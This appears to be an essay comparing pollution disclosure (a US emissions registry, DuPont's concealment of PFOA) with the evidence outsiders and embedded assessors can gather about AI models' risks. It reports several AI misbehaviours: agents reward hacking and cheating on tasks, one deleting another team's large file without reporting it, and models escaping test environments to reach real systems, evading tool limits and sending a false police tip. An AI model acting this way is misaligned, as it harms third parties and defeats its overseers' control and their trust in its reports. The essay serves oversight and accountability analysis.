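Researchers discovered from paperwork alone that electric utilities in the US voluntary greenhouse gas registry, one of Lyon and Maxwell's examples of greenwash, were reporting reductions while their emissions rose. The original rules let participants report single projects and choose which gases to report, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006). Participants could also compare their emissions with any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical baseline, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a press release about an early version of the research. A utility whose emissions rose from 10 million to 11 million tons could thus report a reduction of 1 million by claiming that it would otherwise have emitted 12 million.

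Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared what utilities reported to the registry with what they actually emitted. They could calculate actual emissions because utilities also had to file detailed fuel-use data with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and each ton of carbon in the fuel produces about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide. A plant that burns a million tons of coal with a carbon content of 60%, for example, emits about 2.2 million tons. Utilities that stayed out of the registry cut their emissions, while participants as a group did not. In the early version of the study, actual emissions had increased in 323 of the 550 reports. Taking part had no significant effect on changes in a utility's carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide it emits relative to its output.

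According to the 2007 press release, participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups, but in the published article, pressure from such groups made participation less likely. Kim and Lyon take the published result as a sign that the groups regarded the registry as greenwash. That result is safer to use, and it fits the idea that scrutiny discourages slanted reporting. But participants also tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure, which might be expected to report candidly because they are so visible. Their visibility did not have that effect, perhaps because the rules allowed the omissions.

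The fuel data came from the utilities too. The check worked because a different regulator had required the figures for a different purpose, under rules that gave the utilities less discretion in reporting.

Compulsory reporting of emissions has a better record. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) summarizes a study of the federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. The study found that large power plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions by more than 7% when they had to disclose them. Emissions at some small, exempt plants rose by at least 25%, so part of the reduction may have been a shift to plants that didn't have to report.

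The US government is now trying to end most of that programme. About 8,200 large emitters must report each year (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). In September 2025, EPA proposed to end this requirement for 46 source categories. Only oil and gas companies would still have duties, and most of them would not have to report until 2034, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (*EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*). EPA has since moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March to 30 October 2026 and left the rest of the proposal for later (EPA, 2026, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*). State rules may fill part of the gap, though California has delayed the deadline under its own corporate emissions law by three months (Johnson, 2026, *California delays emissions reporting deadline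 by 3 months*).

Reported methane emissions can depend heavily on the method used to calculate them. Many oil and gas companies publicly asked EPA to keep the reporting programme, but Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, used public records to show that the industry was also pressing to weaken a revised rule for calculating methane. An industry consultant predicted in 2025 that the new method would raise some companies' reported emissions by four to ten times. In spring 2026, another estimated the increase at roughly 16%. The new method would not change the amount of gas leaking from the wells. EPA's overhaul of the rule was still pending when Santarsiero wrote in August 2026.

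### What DuPont knew about the tap water

In 1984, the chemical company DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their own homes, public fountains and other places near its plant in West Virginia. The samples contained PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon. A neighbour could have collected the same samples, but residents and regulators knew almost nothing about the chemical until the early 2000s, according to *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026), which draws on thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits. By 2003, the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA.

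To test water for a chemical, people need to know that it exists and have some reason to suspect it. They also need toxicology to interpret a reading, and in this case DuPont and its supplier 3M had it. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical did not break down and that it built up in the body. After a 3M study in 1981 found birth defects in rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit but did not alert the authorities or the neighbours.

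US law depended on companies to volunteer their findings. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, EPA needed evidence of substantial risk before it could require tests of a chemical already in use, and that evidence realistically had to come from the manufacturer. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its filings, including APFO, FC-143 and C8, which made the filings hard to connect. When it found exposure well above its own guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. It also switched to an outside laboratory whose results were half as high.

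DuPont also avoided learning more. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In the greenwash model's terms, they were keeping the informed probability low. Other companies had also held back information. When EPA offered a temporary amnesty that year for late reports of chemical risks, the industry sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

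Shapira and Zingales calculate whether silence made financial sense in 1984. Building and running an incinerator to cut emissions would have cost about $19 million in 1984 terms. DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion in fines and settlements, but most of the money was due decades later, so its value in 1984 was only about $100 million. Ignoring damage to reputation, continuing to pollute was cheaper as long as the chance of being caught and punished was below 19%.

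Nobody knows how likely the executives thought they were to be caught. Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance they had in mind was probably below 19%, because four unlikely events had to happen for DuPont to be exposed. One was that the farmers who first sued found a lawyer through a family connection who normally defended chemical companies. He knew enough to notice a single passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of documents. Shapira and Zingales point out that four independent events with even odds would all happen only 6.25% of the time. This reasoning probably understates the risk, since some other chain of events could have exposed DuPont. But the farmers had become suspicious only because their cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Otherwise, the secret might have lasted much longer.

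Outsiders could measure the pollution well once they knew what to look for. The lawyers used settlement money to pay about 65,000 residents for blood tests and interviews. An independent panel of scientists then linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

### Where the contrast with AI is sharpest

The difference between pollution and AI is therefore one of degree, and it is greatest for known pollutants that leave the site in large amounts, such as nitrogen oxides from a car or a large plume of methane, and for carbon dioxide from a power station with recorded fuel use. An outsider can measure or calculate these in standard units, and someone else can repeat the work and expect a similar answer. The dangers of an AI model have no such units, and test results can change depending on how the tester sets up the test.

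The contrast is smaller for annual totals, such as a company's methane emissions. Outsiders can show that an official total is too low, as the aircraft surveys did, but they have to extrapolate from brief observations. Dividing the total among companies is harder still when their wells are close together.

The difference between environmental disclosure and AI safety claims is smallest for facts known only inside the company, such as what an unfamiliar chemical does to the body, which tests managers decided not to run, and what they knew when they published a report. Here, DuPont's neighbours were little better off than someone reading a system card today. Their one advantage was that PFOA stayed in their water and blood, so investigators could still find it decades later. If an AI model does something dangerous in an internal test and the developer leaves it out of the system card, there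 may be no trace of it outside the company.

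## What outsiders can measure about an AI model, and what only its developer knows

Some facts about an AI model are easier for outsiders to discover than an omitted internal test. Anyone with an account and some money can measure how often a released model cheats on tasks. Outsiders usually need the developer's help to find out what the same model can do with its safeguards off. If a model did something alarming inside the company, the evidence is in the company's logs, and outsiders will probably never learn of it unless the company checks those logs and tells them what it found.

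| Kind of evidence | Who can obtain it | What it covers | Nearest equivalent for pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open testing | Anyone with access to the released model | How the model behaves, how well its safeguards hold | Benzene at a refinery's fence |
| Permitted testing | Testers whom the developer admits | What the model can do without safeguards, how it behaves before release | An inspection inside the plant |
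| Company records | The developer | Internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it), unreleased models, unreported test runs, monitoring logs, near misses | DuPont's toxicology files |

Which tests outsiders can run without permission depends on how the developer distributes the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as one of Nvidia's Nemotron series, and try to strip out its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers, so outsiders need the company's cooperation to run the same experiment on those models.

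### Open testing

A large recent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on newly released models and publish the results. They keep the test items private to keep them out of training data. The tracker has 78 reports on individual models and 17 benchmarks, which cover matters such as whether a model can be talked into helping with chemical weapons.

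One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) scores well without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

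The rates differ enormously:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
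| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the better models is uncertain. But its result clearly differs from Grok 4.7's, and Gray Swan could establish that without relying on either developer's system card.

Open testing can also check the kind of claim developers make in system cards. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode and audited every attempt. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution, so only 26.1% of attempts were honest successes. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had reported pass rates of nearly 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking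 exercises, without an audit for cheating.

That doesn't show that Anthropic hid anything, because a developer that never looked for cheating in its results has no finding to withhold. In the greenwash model, the probability that the developer was informed (θ) was low for that fact. Outsiders who test a model can't tell whether its developer didn't look or looked and kept quiet.

These measurements are also less stable than a benzene reading. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts in another collection, though the different denominators explain some of the gap. When Kouremetis added increasingly stern warnings to the instructions, the models' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. A cheating rate therefore depends on the tasks, the instructions and who decides what counts as cheating, as well as on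 the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to read transcripts of its own tests, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

Gray Swan's tracker has limits that better tests would not remove. It covers only released models, and it can't show what a developer knew when writing a system card. It will also tend to miss rare behaviour, because it runs 25 scenarios five times each, or 125 runs in total. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, there is an 88% chance that the behaviour won't appear in any of those 125, while a company with millions of users will see it often if it checks.

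Readers also have to trust Gray Swan, because its test items are private and nobody else can repeat the test. The company pays for its public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are not evidence that the results are slanted, but a second tester without them would be useful.

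Open testing also depends on the developer's tolerance. A developer can close a tester's account, whereas a refinery can't stop its neighbours from sampling the air. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for independent testers. Company policies often discouraged independent testing.

Outsiders can also collect user complaints without anyone's permission. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts and gives 121 of them its highest severity rating. The reports are unverified, and a popular model will attract more of them than an obscure one that behaves worse. This makes them a poor basis for ranking developers, though they are useful for suggesting what to test.

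### Permitted testing

When a model has strong safeguards, public tests mostly measure those safeguards. To find out what the model can do without them, testers need a version with the safeguards removed, and for a closed model only the developer can supply one.

The UK institute had such a version when it tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team defended the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

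The institute warns that these results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, when safeguards are on. But the models' abilities matter if someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the model. Someone with an ordinary account could have tried the same simulation, been refused, and learned almost nothing about these abilities.

The developer's control over access can limit what readers learn from outside evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes terms under which outside evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. The company also wrote its own summary of their main findings.

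Outside assessors sometimes review a developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a company study of whether a malicious user could retrain a model to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Because the experiments were expensive to repeat, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. They recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some of them. Such a review is useful, but assessors can only catch what the company has measured and shared. Assessors whom developers now place inside their companies may see more.

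### Company records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching its own logs and, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

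Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling files to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found nothing else as severe.

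Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. An outsider running a few hundred tests would almost certainly have seen none, and would also have needed to reproduce a configuration error that nobody had noticed. But Anthropic itself held the January transcripts for about seven months without knowing what was in them, so θ can be well below 1 even for events on a company's own servers.

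In October Anthropic reported a milder group of cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It judged the real-world impact minimal.

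Outsiders can do little to check that judgment because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, and left out details that might expose weaknesses in their systems. One case became public anyway. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

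This incident did leave a trace outside the company, in the police department's system, but the trace didn't help, presumably because nothing about the tip showed that an AI model had written it. Similarly, in the DuPont case, the chemical was in the neighbours' water for years before anyone outside the company knew to look for it.

### What developers could report about internal use

The models a company uses internally are the hardest for outsiders to observe, and the company may rely on them heavily. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should disclose about these models. It focuses on models that do privileged tasks, meaning work that shapes the developer's own research, training or infrastructure. It includes publicly available models, because a model that helps train its successor raises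 the same questions about oversight whether or not the public can use it.

Their main worry is that a faulty or compromised model could skew safety research, plant vulnerabilities in the company's code or poison the next model's training data. A thief might also steal a model, or a few insiders might use one without anyone checking them. Regulators can't judge these risks if they don't know what the models do day to day.

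| Category | Examples of what to disclose | What outsiders would learn | Why a developer might hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, benchmark scores, share of internal computing they use | Whether abilities have jumped before a release | Rivals could infer its strategy and speed up |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human steering, how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews | How far an error could spread | Admitting to light oversight could attract scrutiny |
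| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Whether the safeguards match the risk | Details could help someone evade them, and weak results look bad |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, how staff can raise concerns | Whether anyone could catch a problem or misuse | Inadequate procedures would become visible |

Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change in use. They prefer a separate report to a section in the system card, because a company may use a model for months of research that never leads to a particular release. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. They acknowledge that significant changes may come so often that companies rush the reports.

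They also pick out four disclosures that they think would help most for the least burden and risk to the company:

1. which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond
2. how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
3. what safeguards apply to internal use
4. what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

This is a sensible way to get companies started, but it is weak protection against selective disclosure. A developer could answer the first and third questions in full without revealing one bad result. The first covers what the company watches for, not what it has seen. Scores on misalignment tests and the results of attempts to defeat the safeguards are in the longer list but not among the four. The question about human review is the most likely to produce an embarrassing number, and Charnock and colleagues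 suggest that the answer may belong in private summaries to regulators.

Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can verify its claims. But they think the incentive to mislead is weak, because published reports form a written record that regulators can use if the claims later prove false. In the greenwash model, however, a written record raises the expected penalty for an omission only if someone eventually discovers the truth, and Charnock and colleagues describe internal use as the area where outsiders are least likely to do so.

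METR is concerned that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. DuPont's executives chose to put off studying the effects of exposure until someone sued. Anthropic could likewise have avoided its embarrassment in October by not searching its logs.

### Who gets watched

Campaigners could tell that an oil company was in a polluting industry without reading its environmental report. Marquis and colleagues' explanation of why heavy polluters were candid depends on this.

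Outsiders who want to rank AI developers by risk often have to rely on what the developers publish. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, and if it reports them, it will look worse. Outsiders could then focus on the most forthcoming developer instead of the most dangerous one.

Lyon and Maxwell's model can show what that would do. The earlier company has a reputation (r) of 0.6 and θ of 0.5, and its manager knows of one success and one failure. Publishing both leaves the company worth 1.0, while silence would leave it worth about 0.86 if investors expect such companies to disclose in full. If the penalty for publishing only the success is large enough, the company therefore publishes both.

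If publishing a failure also brings criticism that lowers the company's payoff by 0.2, and a silent rival avoids that criticism, then publishing both is worth only 0.8 and the company does better by saying nothing. Even a modest loss from candour can therefore undo the deterrent, and a heavier penalty for omission wouldn't help, because a company that says nothing isn't penalised.

Some evidence suggests that attention follows disclosure and access. The police complaint about the false tip came after Anthropic had investigated itself. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in Scientific American on a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). Both developers in the headline cooperate with the UK institute. The Zero Energy result covers only OpenAI's models, and the institute expects to test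 other developers' models later. Until it does, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or were just tested first.

These are anecdotes, though, and the criticism may have been deserved, since an AI model did send the police a false tip. Criticism also hasn't silenced Anthropic so far. It published its July, September and October reports within eleven weeks. It may have done so because it expected the incidents to leak, cared about its reputation for openness, or thought disclosure was right. Readers can't tell these motives apart from the reports alone.

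Publishing can also earn a developer credit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, partly for its risk assessments and its communication about risk. OpenAI came second, and the institute praised it as the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. A developer that cares about such grades has a reason to publish more.

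A ranking based on documentation can miss how models behave. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI models to score the public documentation for 50 models, with extra weight on safety. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. A year later, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in about one in 25. The models had changed by then, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, the documentation scores would have given no reason to target one company over the other.

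Open testing is therefore the best answer to the targeting problem. In Gray Swan's results for reward hacking, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers that publish the most about safety, are in the top seven places, and models from xAI and Google are at the bottom. A campaigner, customer or regulator can now see that Grok 4.7's result needs an explanation, even if xAI never mentions reward hacking. Outsiders no longer need developers' help to rank AI products on conduct that shows up often in released models.

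Ranking the companies is harder. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so Google ranks either fairly well or last, depending on the model. The ranking also depends on which danger is measured. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Trucost could add up the damage from arsenic and greenhouse gases because it put a dollar value on each. There is no agreed dollar value for a cheated task or for tricking a model into helping with chemical weapons, so nobody can combine them into one measure of the harm a developer does.

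Capability might serve as a rough substitute. Outsiders can measure how well released models write code or find security flaws, and developers with more capable models have more potential to cause harm. Outsiders could then scrutinize the developers of the most capable models, whether or not those developers publish much. But like Trucost's estimates from industry and sales, this measure would be little help in identifying which companies are more careless than their direct competitors.

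Public tests don't cover a developer's records. To learn which developer lets models rewrite its training systems with the least supervision, outsiders must rely on the developers' own accounts and anything their chosen evaluators publish. On questions like this, the company that discloses the most can still be the easiest to criticize.

### Too few developers to repeat the study

Marquis and colleagues studied 4,750 companies to check whether the most closely watched polluters report more candidly. Researchers could do the same for AI developers if there were thousands of them, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks.

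With twelve developers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the environmental study's main effect, 0.44 standard deviations, is treated roughly as a correlation, a study of twelve developers would have less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect that size, and a reliable test would need nearly 40.

The combined effects, such as the one involving campaign groups, were better evidence for deterrence but much smaller. By the same rough calculation, detecting one would take about 1,600 developers. They would also need to be spread across many countries, but nine of METR's twelve developers are American or have an American parent company.

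Gray Swan has 78 model reports, but models from the same developer share its staff, policies and lawyers, so counting models instead of companies doesn't give researchers 78 independent cases. Researchers also have no score for AI that weights each omission by the harm it conceals, which they would need before running any regression.

Outsiders can compare a single developer before and after a change in scrutiny, or trace how particular facts came out. Anthropic's fourth incident is a small example. Staff found the missed transcripts because they were preparing files for an outside evaluator, so the prospect of outside review improved the company's own knowledge. This is weaker than evidence of deterrence, because Anthropic had already decided to share the files.

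## Assessors inside AI companies as a substitute for outside measurement

When evidence stays inside a company, an independent party can go in to examine it. Anthropic and OpenAI both began to allow this in autumn 2026. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with staff-like access to a developer, and Anthropic compares the role to that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks.

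In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues for placing assessors inside AI companies. The paper argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the escape into Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, or what managers do when a monitor raises an alarm.

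### What the agreements allow

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The agreements that followed differ a good deal.

Anthropic's arrangement is the broader of the two. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. The team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

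A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with an agreed subject. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor and developer | What it examines | Main limits on its public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
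| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
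| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of its terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. Transluce staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, the models' raw written reasoning, and a large number of transcripts from past training and tests. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides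 on any request for more access. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. This could make omissions harder to find, since an employee may be the only person who can tell an assessor that a test exists. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

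OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors also include a period for fixing problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a company's public report was misleading, because the way to fix that problem is to publish the finding.

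If no law obliges a developer to accept an audit, the developer can presumably end one too. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic would be able to revoke any authority METR had there. OpenAI may not need to revoke anything, because Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. OpenAI and Transluce intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

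### What assessors have found so far

On 5 November, METR published its first large finding from inside Anthropic. It concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which outsiders have little chance of measuring. The work began in August, before the October arrangement, so it is better evidence about deep access in general than about embedding.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week assessment in which a small team examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed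 the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, so the twofold figure is much less certain than the headlines suggested.

The more important result for selective disclosure came from comparing the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version it gave METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the public report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

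A factor of two matters because Anthropic's own safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the doubling threshold has been crossed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and read only the public version.

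This is a mild case of selective disclosure, if it is one at all. Anthropic's public sentence was true on its central estimate, which was more likely too high than too low, according to the private report. But readers of the public version couldn't tell how close to the line the company thought it was. They learned this later because an assessor had read both versions. Anthropic had also given the assessor the private version, which a company determined to hide the difference would not have done.

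METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found a smaller error in the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, where the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and judged the report's own evidence inadequate. The review's scope did not include whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report, which is the question an auditor of selective disclosure most needs to answer.

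### What an assessor changes and what redaction takes back

An embedded assessor with the relevant files sharply raises α, the chance in Lyon and Maxwell's model that someone proves and punishes an omission, because the assessor is already looking and knows where to look. If the penalty for an exposed omission equals the difference in value between a success and a failure, and the assessor would expose 80% of omissions, the expected penalty is 0.8. That is above the 0.60 at which the company with a reputation (r) of 0.6 and an informed probability (θ) of 0.5 discloses everything.

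Now suppose that the assessor's work is just as good, but redactions keep half of those discoveries out of the public report, and only the public would have punished the company for them. The expected penalty falls to 0.4, below 0.43, so the company goes back to hiding every failure it can hide behind a success.

An assessor can also change what outsiders believe about θ. If it reports that the company ran a certain test, even without giving the score, outsiders will no longer mistake the company's silence for ignorance. They can then treat the missing score as a bad one, as Grossman's buyers did with an unlabelled box of apples. A list of completed tests could therefore do a surprising amount of good while revealing much less than the results would.

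Redaction also weakens the inference that a withheld result is bad. Readers no longer wonder whether the company knows the result, but the company may be hiding it from competitors, which is Verrecchia's problem of costly disclosure. That reason is often genuine, so readers can't assume the worst about every blacked-out passage.

Unlike the activist in the model, who investigates only when a company boasts of a success, METR and Apollo can report on subjects the company has never mentioned. They can also look for failures the company doesn't know about, as METR is due to do in OpenAI's training run. A developer with an assessor inside therefore takes a greater risk than DuPont did by putting off an awkward study, because the assessor may do it first if the agreed scope covers it.

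How much redaction weakens a report depends on what it removes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Such statements help readers distinguish a report that is missing a few details from one they must largely take on trust.

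Anthropic justified the November redactions by saying the information could speed up other AI developers. More generally, it argues that some safety evidence would help malicious actors and that some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The argument about rivals deserves more weight than trade secrets usually get, because if AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing the methods behind the acceleration would make it worse. But the same argument would also cover most of the evidence on this subject that could embarrass Anthropic, and Anthropic decides where to apply it.

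Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that expert verdicts can replace public evidence at this stage. Accountants can check a company's books in private because they agree on how to do it. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so one team's verdict reflects that team's judgment, and other researchers can't improve on a method they haven't seen.

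In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed a proposed compromise, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. Time limits would work best for commercial secrets, which lose their value quickly in this field, and less well for details that could help someone build a weapon.

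OpenAI's agreements include a partial substitute for publication. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. A board committee can impose a penalty that doesn't depend on the public, although it would be punishing its own company. Apollo can't publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers can then ask about these refusals.

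### What changed auditors' behaviour in Gujarat

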